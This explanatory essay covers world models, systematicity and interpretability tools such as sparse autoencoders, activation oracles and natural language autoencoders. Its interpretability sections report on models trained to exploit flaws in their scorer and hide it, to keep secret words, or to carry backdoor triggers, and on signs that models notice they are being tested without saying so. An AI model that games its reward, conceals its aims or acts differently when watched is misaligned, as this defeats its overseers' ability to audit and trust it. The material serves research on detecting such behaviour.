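Yann LeCun, one of the researchers who developed modern neural networks, thinks predicting words is the wrong way to learn about the world. Much of what people know about how objects move and fall never appears in text, because everyone has seen it. Predicting video pixel by pixel has a different problem, because most of the detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and doesn't matter.

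In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a vector that summarizes the next state of the world, so it can leave out unpredictable detail. During training, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns what the system can see now, *x*, into a vector.
2. A second encoder turns what it should predict, *y*, into another vector. This can be a later moment or a hidden part of the same scene.
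3. A predictor estimates the second vector from the first and, if the system can act, from its action *a*.
4. Training reduces the distance between the estimate and the second vector:

```
error = distance( predictor( encoder(x), a ), encoder′(y) )
```

Suppose the first vector is (2, 1) and records a ball's position and speed. The predictor adds the speed to the position and gets (3, 1). If the next frame is also encoded as (3, 1), the error is zero, even if the leaves behind the ball have moved. Real JEPA vectors are much longer, and their entries don't have such clear meanings.

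If both encoders turned every scene into (0, 0), the error in this form of training would always be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. One remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. Another is to penalize encoders whose vectors vary too little.

Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. To have a robot pick up an object, they gave it a picture of the goal. The robot used the predictor to compare possible sequences of movements, made the first movement of the sequence whose predicted result was closest to the goal, and then planned again. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% when the robot moved unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

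Quentin Garrido and colleagues tested an earlier version, V-JEPA, on pairs of videos in which one showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. The system passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video. It passed 98% of the time on one set of videos, while models that predicted pixels and language models with vision scored close to chance. The comparison isn't quite even, because the language models had to answer in words. On IntPhys 2, a harder set that Meta released later in 2025, the video models tested did little better than chance.

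These results support learning from video, but they don't show that learning from words fails. The Othello model predicted only the names of moves, yet it developed an abstract representation of the board's state. Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A linear map could translate between their vectors, and the match improved with model size. In another experiment, a linear map from an image model into a language model often let the language model write accurate captions. Text seems to convey much of the structure that images show directly, although similar arrangements of vectors don't prove that the models represent the same things.

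LeCun therefore disagrees with the developers of language models about what the vectors should have to predict, not about format. His systems and theirs both hold their knowledge in weights and activations. The difference in what they predict is less clear in newer robot systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movement, so it can favour internal states that help the robot act successfully. On their theory, this connects the system to the world more directly than a camera alone would.

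### Systematic thought as a standard

A link to the world is only part of what people expect from understanding. Queloz's *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* discusses a device that lights up whenever it detects a certain kind of thing. Someone could use it to sort objects perfectly without knowing what follows from its classifications. On one influential view, a person understands "dog" only if they also grasp, for instance, that a dog can be a pet and can't be a bird.

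Queloz, a philosopher, proposes a standard based on such connections. Systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense concerns which thoughts a thinker can have. He revives an older sense, in which systematicity is an ideal that a body of thought can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It makes six demands:

- explicitness: stating what was implicit
- consistency: avoiding contradictions
- coherence: connecting claims so that they support one another
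- comprehensiveness: leaving no gaps
- principledness: deriving particular judgements from general principles
- parsimony: using few principles

He argues that users need this more than a view of a model's inner workings. Suppose a model names Austin as the capital of Texas in one conversation and, in another, directs someone to Houston to visit the state government. It could give a plausible explanation for each answer, but the explanations wouldn't make sense together. Users also couldn't rely on a model that invented a new principle for every answer.

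How much systematicity a system needs depends on its purpose and its users. A program that summarizes documents mainly has to be accurate, while a model used in fundamental physics should trace its results to general principles. When a decision affects people's rights, those people need to see that the system treats similar cases alike.

Queloz's standard can't replace the others, though. A model could give reasons for a set of claims that are consistent but false, and its explanations could fit together without describing how it reached its answers. He allows for this by distinguishing explanations of what caused an answer from justifications for accepting it. A user deciding whether to accept a diagnosis may need only the justification, but someone checking the model for a hidden aim needs to know what caused the answer.

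### Which criteria depend on the format?

Most of these standards apply to symbols and vectors alike, but two concern the internal form of the representation:

| Criterion of understanding | What decides whether a system meets it | Does it depend on format? |
|---|---|---|
| Referring to things in the world | What its states carry information about, and why it has them | No |
| Having a coherent world model | Whether it handles detours, edits and new questions correctly | No |
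| Giving connected reasons | Whether its claims support one another | No |
| Behaving systematically | Whether it handles new combinations | No |
| Having systematic representations | Whether its states have parts that it can recombine | Yes |
| Reasoning with symbolic variables | Whether it holds rules in the form "for every m and n" | Yes |

*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* warns that researchers often confuse systematic behaviour with systematic representations and then draw conflicting conclusions about what networks can do. Systematic representations don't require written symbols, since vectors can also have parts that can be recombined.

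In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Walid Saba defends the strictest criterion for understanding. He compares two systems that calculate 3 × (5 + 2). One uses rules for addition and multiplication that apply to all numbers, while the other looks for something similar in its training data. Saba argues that only the first understands arithmetic, because only it can explain its answer and calculate any other expression. He concludes that neural networks will never truly understand, since they lack symbolic variables.

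His examples of failure come from GPT-4o and o1, which are too old to support a claim about what networks will never do. His second system also describes Claude 3.5 Haiku poorly, since that model combines an estimate with an exact last digit when it adds. But he has a point about generality. Queloz considers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge largely met, partly because of Lake and Baroni's network, yet Goodale and Mascarenhas found that just changing a colour could make this network fail.

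That failure showed up in the network's answers, without anyone looking for symbols inside it. A symbolic program can fail in the same way if its rule doesn't match what its author meant, as R1 did when it gave Washington as the state capital for Dallas.

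## Can a network's vectors be translated into words that people can trust?

To read a trained network, people have to translate its vectors from a format that suits computation into one they can understand. The Jacobian lens translates an activation into a ranked list of words, and other tools translate it into a list of named features or a paragraph of English. Someone who knows both languages can check an ordinary translation against the original. But nobody can read an activation directly, so people need other ways to check its translation.

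### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the features that superposition has packed together in a network's activations. An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into a code and then rebuild the input from that code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code has many more entries than the activation it encodes, but only a few are active at once. Each entry gives the strength of one feature.

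For an activation *h*, a common version works as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies *h* by a grid of weights, adds a fixed shift and sets negative results to zero (the function ReLU). This gives a list of feature strengths, *f*.
2. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up, which gives the reconstruction *ĥ*.
3. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the loss as small as possible.

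```
f    = ReLU( W_enc h + b_enc )
ĥ    = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ ( f₁ + f₂ + … )
```

The first part of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part penalizes active features, with weight λ. Other versions instead keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

Suppose an autoencoder has the feature directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). It could use the first two directions with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or the third alone with strength 2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.28 and 0.2, so training favours the single feature. The loss is lowest, at 0.1975, when that feature's strength is 1.95, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the added error. This kind of penalty therefore makes the autoencoder leave part of the activation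 unexplained.

### Naming the features

Nothing in the loss rewards features that people can understand. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that someone has to establish after training whether people can understand them. A person or a language model looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label for what those passages have in common. Many features turn out to be readable and correspond to things like people and places, grammatical patterns or behaviour relevant to safety.

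Researchers test a label by checking how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other text. This test can't distinguish what a feature represents from something that occurs alongside it. If most passages about Texas in the sample were about oil, the labels "Texas" and "oil" would do about equally well. Researchers would discover which label was wrong only if they tested them on a passage about, for example, oil in Norway.

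Sparse autoencoders have also underperformed on some practical tasks. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes limited to a sparse autoencoder's features, especially on new kinds of prompt. One likely reason is that an ordinary probe can use the whole activation, including whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. But a probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects, so sparse autoencoders remain more useful when nobody knows what to look for.

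### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the models they wanted to examine to do this. The prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, after the copy's second layer, the researchers rescale one activation to the length of the vector already there and add it to that vector.

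The oracles trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about instructions the examined model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations they were given. For a model with eight billion parameters, training took only ten hours on one graphics processor.

The tests were quite different from the training. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. In another test, models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle saw only activations from a sentence with a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, it was right about 14% of the time on models with public weights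 and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The public models themselves could answer such questions more than 80% of the time.

Oracles often guess wrong without expressing any doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes two further problems. One is vagueness, where an answer fits any text and so can't be wrong. The other is text inversion, where the oracle infers the text from the activation and answers as any reader of that text could. Such an answer may be true without revealing anything about the model's own processing.

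Better training questions and repeated asking both reduced these problems. On a secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but this rule discarded about four fifths of the cases. Even with extra training for particular tasks, the oracles did no better than linear probes.

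### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA learns by rebuilding activations, but its code is an English description. Because it learns this way, it doesn't need training questions with known answers, unlike an activation oracle.

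An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces a vector. Training aims to minimize the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

```
loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(text)‖²
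variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the mean activation)
```

If always guessing the mean gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA has a loss of 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 of the variance.

At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers gave both copies a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this training, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbalizer for text that led to better reconstructions, raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A further penalty kept its writing close to the style of the warm start.

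The NLA's descriptions have helped researchers find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

In a more demanding test, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it did so. With an NLA, auditors could find the cause of the model's behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. But the NLA's verbalizer, which writes the text, began as a copy of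 the suspect model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than the activation. This may not matter for an audit, but it weakens the claim that the text translates the activation.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave a natural language autoencoder (NLA) the difference between the activations of an original model and those of a version trained to keep a word secret. The NLA's descriptions revealed the word for most of the models tested.

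NLAs take a lot of compute to run, since describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Many of the claims in their descriptions are also false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that for Opus 4.6's NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 28% of claims about the people or things mentioned and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and treat them as hypotheses.

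### Rebuilding a vector from false sentences

The same post tested whether good reconstruction requires a mostly true description by comparing two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One was trained in the normal way, and the other was given a warm start with descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
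| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although over 99% of its claims were false. This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when told to make everything false. An NLA trained only on each description's final paragraph, which deals with that word, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in regular ways the reconstructor could learn.

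Reinforcement learning removed some false content. When every description in the warm start ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps because it took up space and didn't help the reconstructor. Training therefore removes sentences that are useless, but it can keep a false one that helps reconstruction. The experiment used one small model and much less training data than Anthropic had used. Even its normal NLA made far more false claims than Anthropic's, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models.

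Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worried that the two copies might develop a code hidden in the wording, but they found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction. But these tests can't rule out that the reconstructor relies on falsehoods. In one false description, Claude placed the origin of a Latin American textile art in Portuguese fishing villages. If the reconstructor learned to associate such claims with texts about Latin American textiles, a French translation would work just as well and would still mislead a human reader.

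### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing an activation from its description tests only whether the description picks out the right activation. They compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Similarly, a description might mention words like "sorry" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough to reconstruct the activation, the claim about the decision can be false without affecting the reconstruction score.

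*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this gap by using a published NLA's reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor ranked an activation's description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but ranked it above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The study treated the verbalizer's own text as true, so some of the original descriptions probably contained errors too. It also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about what a model intends, which are harder to check and matter more for oversight.

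Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, changed the training goal for the last 50 steps by adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but using the reward and penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that longer training could improve reconstruction while making the descriptions less informative about a text's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer.

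Their results also include some of the best evidence that NLAs recover something useful. Qwen3-8B was better at judging an author's age or native language, or a book's period, from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. The descriptions seem to have contained information that the model had encoded but couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either source.

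### Concepts without a word

Even without any deception, translating a vector into words can fail if the language has no word for what the vector represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it. A tool that has to produce sentences will give the closest description it can, whereas a sparse autoencoder can leave a feature unnamed.

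A label that nearly matches a feature can be misleading. If someone labelled the Othello model's feature for "my disc" as "black disc", the label would be right only when black was about to move.

How common such mismatches are depends partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* uses it to argue that people could learn to read an advanced system's entire model of the world. The argument runs roughly as follows:

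1. The world itself makes some ways of summarizing it more efficient than others.
2. Any learner with limited capacity benefits from finding these summaries.
3. People and neural networks both have limited capacity.
4. So they will share many concepts, even in areas where they learned separately.

The essay adds that many parts of a system need access to the same concepts, which favours a consistent format. If the format is consistent, people might work it out once instead of decoding features one by one.

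Some evidence from earlier sections supports convergence, such as the features Claude 3.5 Haiku shares across languages and the linear maps between text-only and image-only models. But people wrote the text and chose what to photograph, so the models may share our concepts because they learned from us. A better test would use networks trained on data that people hadn't sorted into categories, such as raw readings from scientific instruments.

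Other results count against at least the stronger version. The planetary model by Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits accurately without arriving at Newton's concept of force. The essay discusses an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Like other such edits, it worked in only one direction, which suggests that the model didn't keep all its facts about Rome in one place. The author predicts but doesn't show that more capable systems will have a more unified model of the world. Convergence seems likely for everyday concepts that fill the training text, but there is much less reason to expect it where a system has learned something that people don't know.

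### Checks that a translation can fail

A translation becomes credible when it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong. Comparing it with the input text reveals invented details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. But a translator can repeat a mistake, and neither check can test claims about the model's own processing.

Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description of the model's activation mentioned a rabbit, so they rewrote it to be about a mouse. They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors and added the difference to the activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They also tried a stricter test, replacing the activation with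 the vector rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where the planning takes place, the line consistently ended in "mouse".

A label can remain in doubt even after a successful intervention. In another experiment, the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd numbers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured something the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could equally represent the instructions or be a tendency towards a certain output.

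The same dispute arises over whether models know that they are being tested. On ten of 16 evaluations, the NLA's descriptions suggested such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model's written output never mentioned it. The signs became less frequent or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the two explanations on cases where their predictions differ, such as a genuine request laid out like an exam question or a test that looks like ordinary work.

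Predicting behaviour on new inputs is even harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In their own tests, neither longer training nor a better design made NLAs more accurate at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

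Researchers can measure how well a tool finds hidden aims only on models in which they planted the aim themselves. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these models differ from the original in a few narrow ways, while ordinary training changes much more. An aim that arose during ordinary training could be harder to find, and an auditor who found no sign of one wouldn't know whether the model had none or the translation had missed it.

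## Would a symbolic system of equal ability be easier to inspect?

If a system kept its knowledge in symbols, people might not have to translate vectors. MYCIN and Cyc were readable, but neither could do what a language model does, so they don't show whether symbols would stay readable in a more capable system. Because no symbolic system yet matches a language model across its whole range, the evidence comes from thought experiments, very small tasks, and attempts to build capable models that people can still read.

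### Deleting the labels

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that symbolic models look readable mainly because of their labels. His example is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects:

```
season --> rain -------> wet sidewalk --> slippery sidewalk
season --> sprinkler --> wet sidewalk
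```

With the right probabilities attached, a program could use this diagram to work out how likely it is that it rained, given that the sidewalk is slippery. Now replace the labels with arbitrary names:

```
x1 --> x2 --> x4 --> x5
x1 --> x3 --> x4
```

The program would calculate the same probabilities, but a reader could no longer tell what they were about. The diagram could just as well describe someone's sleep. The season affects the room temperature and how much the person exercises, both affect how well they sleep, and their sleep affects how much they get done the next day.

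Wentworth accepts that a causal diagram was never meant to connect its variables to the world, but says people look for this connection when they interpret a network. If they find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what it stands for. To do the same for a symbolic model, they would have to ignore the labels and work out which variable stands for trees. He thinks we are no better at this than at interpreting neurons. People can also mistake a symbolic model's labels for explanations, which doesn't happen with a network's unlabeled neurons.

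The computer scientist Drew McDermott made this complaint in 1976, when he criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, which made the programs seem to do more than they did. He suggested that they call such a part G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

### What a reader can recover without labels

A reader can also use a model's structure to work out what its symbols mean. Suppose a file records which US states border one another but uses a meaningless code for each state. Maine is the only state that borders exactly one other, so a reader who knows that the codes stand for states can identify Maine, then New Hampshire, and work outwards. The reader needs that knowledge because relations between symbols can't by themselves determine what the symbols refer to.

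Designers can also restrict the parts a model is built from. Some programs for analysing measurements over time can only combine parts such as a steady trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. Even if a learning algorithm picks the combination and gives it a random name, an analyst can see from its parts whether the measurements repeat.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wrote in a comment on Wentworth's post that a symbolic model may need far fewer unlabelled parts than a network for the same task. If it needs five and the network needs 5,000, the symbolic model is clearly easier to interpret. But if it needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, people can't interpret either, because even a trillion parts would take almost two million years at one part per minute.

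Today's symbolic models typically have a handful of parts that a person chose. Byrnes expects that if someone scaled them up to general intelligence, they would have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections that an algorithm inferred from data. This is a prediction, but it fits how people build such models, since a person can name five variables by hand but not billions.

### What "transparent" can mean

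Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three properties that people treat as one when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take its input and parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns how the model learns. For linear models, which predict from a weighted sum, one can prove that training reaches a unique solution, but deep networks have no such guarantee.

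Deleting the labels from the sprinkler diagram makes it much less decomposable, but it remains simulatable because anyone can do the sums for five variables. Wentworth's argument is therefore mainly about decomposability, while Byrnes's numbers are relevant to both properties.

Simulatability can mean that a person can follow the whole model, or only that they can follow a single prediction. A decision tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, but each prediction takes only 20 steps, so a person could check any one prediction but not survey the whole tree. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

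Accurate labels don't guarantee decomposability either. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immune systems. Someone who read that weight as the vaccine's effect could be badly wrong, even though the label and the arithmetic were correct.

### The same method as weights and as a program

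We can separate the effect of the format from that of the method by looking at one method in both formats, and modular addition lets us do this. It works like a clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on these sums and worked out the method the networks had learned. The network had one layer, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), and the count started again after 113 numbers, so 70 + 60 was 17.

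The network places each number on a circle, much like the circles for days of the week in larger models, and adds numbers by combining rotations. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the calculation is:

```
w = 2πk / 113
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
score(c)    = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)
            = cos(w(a+b−c))
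```

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer. The frequency *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. If *k* is 1, they are 3.2 degrees apart, and an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. If *k* is 40, they are about 127 degrees apart, and the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, which makes the right answer stand out. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports three to eight frequencies.

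Here is the same method in Python, with uninformative names:

```
from math import sin, cos, pi

def f(a, b):
    def g(c):
        s = 0
        for k in (5, 17, 40):
            w = 2 * pi * k / 113
            x = cos(w*a) * cos(w*b) - sin(w*a) * sin(w*b)
            y = sin(w*a) * cos(w*b) + cos(w*a) * sin(w*b)
            s = s + x * cos(w*c) + y * sin(w*c)
        return s
    return max(range(113), key=g)
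```

A programmer would normally write `(a + b) % 113`, which gives the same answers. Most readers would take a while to see that the longer program adds two numbers, even though every step is visible. So the network is hard to understand partly because of its method, and rewriting that method as code doesn't remove the difficulty.

The rest of the difficulty comes from the weights. In the program, the sines and cosines are written out, and deleting 40 from the list removes that frequency. In the network, Nanda and colleagues had to discover that the weights and activations contained sines and cosines, then confirm it by removing frequencies and checking how the answers changed. The weights can also hold more than one method at once. During training, the network first memorized answers, then gradually built the trigonometric method while the memorized answers were still in the weights, and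 only later lost them.

An explanation of one network may not apply to another, either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that networks trained with different settings can learn different methods for the same task. Modular addition takes one line of code, but in 2026 *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* was still investigating exactly how two-layer networks turn these features into a correct answer.

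Modular addition is an unusually good case for symbols, though, because it can be written as a short program, and no short program is known for recognizing cats. A more realistic comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one with five million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names. The code would probably be easier to search, but it would still be hard to understand.

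### World models written as code

Language models can now write much of this kind of code themselves. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had one write programs that predict what will happen next in two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each program covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". PoE-World combines them by multiplying their predictions:

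```
p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …
```

Each *p* is one program's probability for the next state, and each *θ* is that program's weight. Suppose one program gives 80% to the player moving left and 20% to moving right, while another doesn't model movement and gives 50% to each. With weights of 1, the products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 80% and 20%, so the second program has no effect. If the first program's weight rises to 2, the prediction becomes 94% and 6%. The system fits the weights to its observations and deletes programs whose weight falls too low.

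The system built a model of each game from a demonstration of less than a minute, and a planner used that model to choose moves. The system was also tested on rearranged versions of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. WorldCoder, an earlier method, writes a single program for the whole game, and PPO trains a neural network by trial and error. The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player got the key.

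| Agent | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned quickly and got a key that PPO never reached, but it lost clearly at Pong, where a network with enough practice won. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World predicted the complete next state correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

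The better model was also much longer. PoE-World wrote more than 4,000 lines for Montezuma's Revenge, while WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 and produced a model that let the player fly around the map. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that dividing knowledge into small parts is a separate choice from writing it as code. Neural networks can also be built from separate modules, and code can be written as one tangled block.

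In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method, OneLife, to a game with more rules and more randomness. They rebuilt Crafter, an open-world survival game, so that programs could read its complete state. A language model explored the game once, with no goals or rewards from people, and proposed laws. Each law, such as one for how a zombie moves, has a condition and an effect, and applies only when its condition is met.

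To test the laws, the researchers mixed the true next state with states that broke the rules, such as one in which a character had teleported. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 10.8% using PoE-World's way of fitting the weights and 8.5% for random guessing. It did better than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios. OneLife also picked the better of two plans in all three planning tests, but random guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In one of these tests, the player could craft a sword before fighting zombies or attack at once. OneLife predicted 2.03 and 1.67 points of damage per second for the two plans, while the true values were 2.0 and 1.0.

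In both projects, the labels came from outside the learning process. PoE-World received a list of objects from a detector that the researchers had to adapt by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games. OneLife read its objects from a game state that people had written. A reader can trust the word `skull` in this code because someone had made sure that it referred to skulls. The experiments measured prediction and planning but did not test whether people could find mistakes in the code.

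### A readable model as the result of learning

In *Research Agenda* (2025), the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis proposes to produce a symbolic model of the whole world. He wants it to be about as hard to read as a vast program combined with a physics textbook, which would take a lot of work but no new philosophy. It would contain knowledge but no agent with goals of its own. He argues as follows:

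1. People understand complicated things by breaking them into parts, such as a body into organs and organs into cells. Each step is simple enough to keep in mind.
2. This works because the world itself has such a structure, an idea related to the natural abstraction hypothesis.
3. The shortest complete description of the world would use this structure, because it would state whatever many things have in common only once.
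4. If we measure the length of a description in a language people can read, such as Python, opaque parts become expensive. A neural network would have to list every weight separately.
5. So strong enough compression should produce a model that people can learn to read step by step.

Ruthenis accepts that earlier attempts to learn with symbols failed. He attributes this to the search method, since a good symbolic model may not be reachable by gradually improving a worse one. His proposal requires only the result to be symbolic, so the search can use any method.

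The fifth step is open to doubt because something short isn't necessarily clear. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce some of the least readable code. Ruthenis expects some of this difficulty but thinks practical adjustments could deal with it. The first step also has exceptions, since people can't explain how they recognize a face, and he acknowledges that some human knowledge may be accessible only to intuition.

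The work is at an early stage. Ruthenis divides it into three problems. The first is learning one abstraction from suitable data, and he considers the theory of this well developed. The second is recognizing a familiar structure in a new form, for which he has a concept but no formal account. The third is finding suitable data automatically, for which he has only preliminary ideas.

### Networks with most weights at zero

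In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, which removed most of the network's connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining part, called the circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

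The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records whether it is single or double. Attention finds the mark using the first neuron and copies its type from the second. Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and the researchers confirmed that it does. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary networks of similar ability.

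Gao and colleagues report that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They see considerable room for improvement but think sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also haven't managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Each circuit they explained by hand took a researcher about a day.

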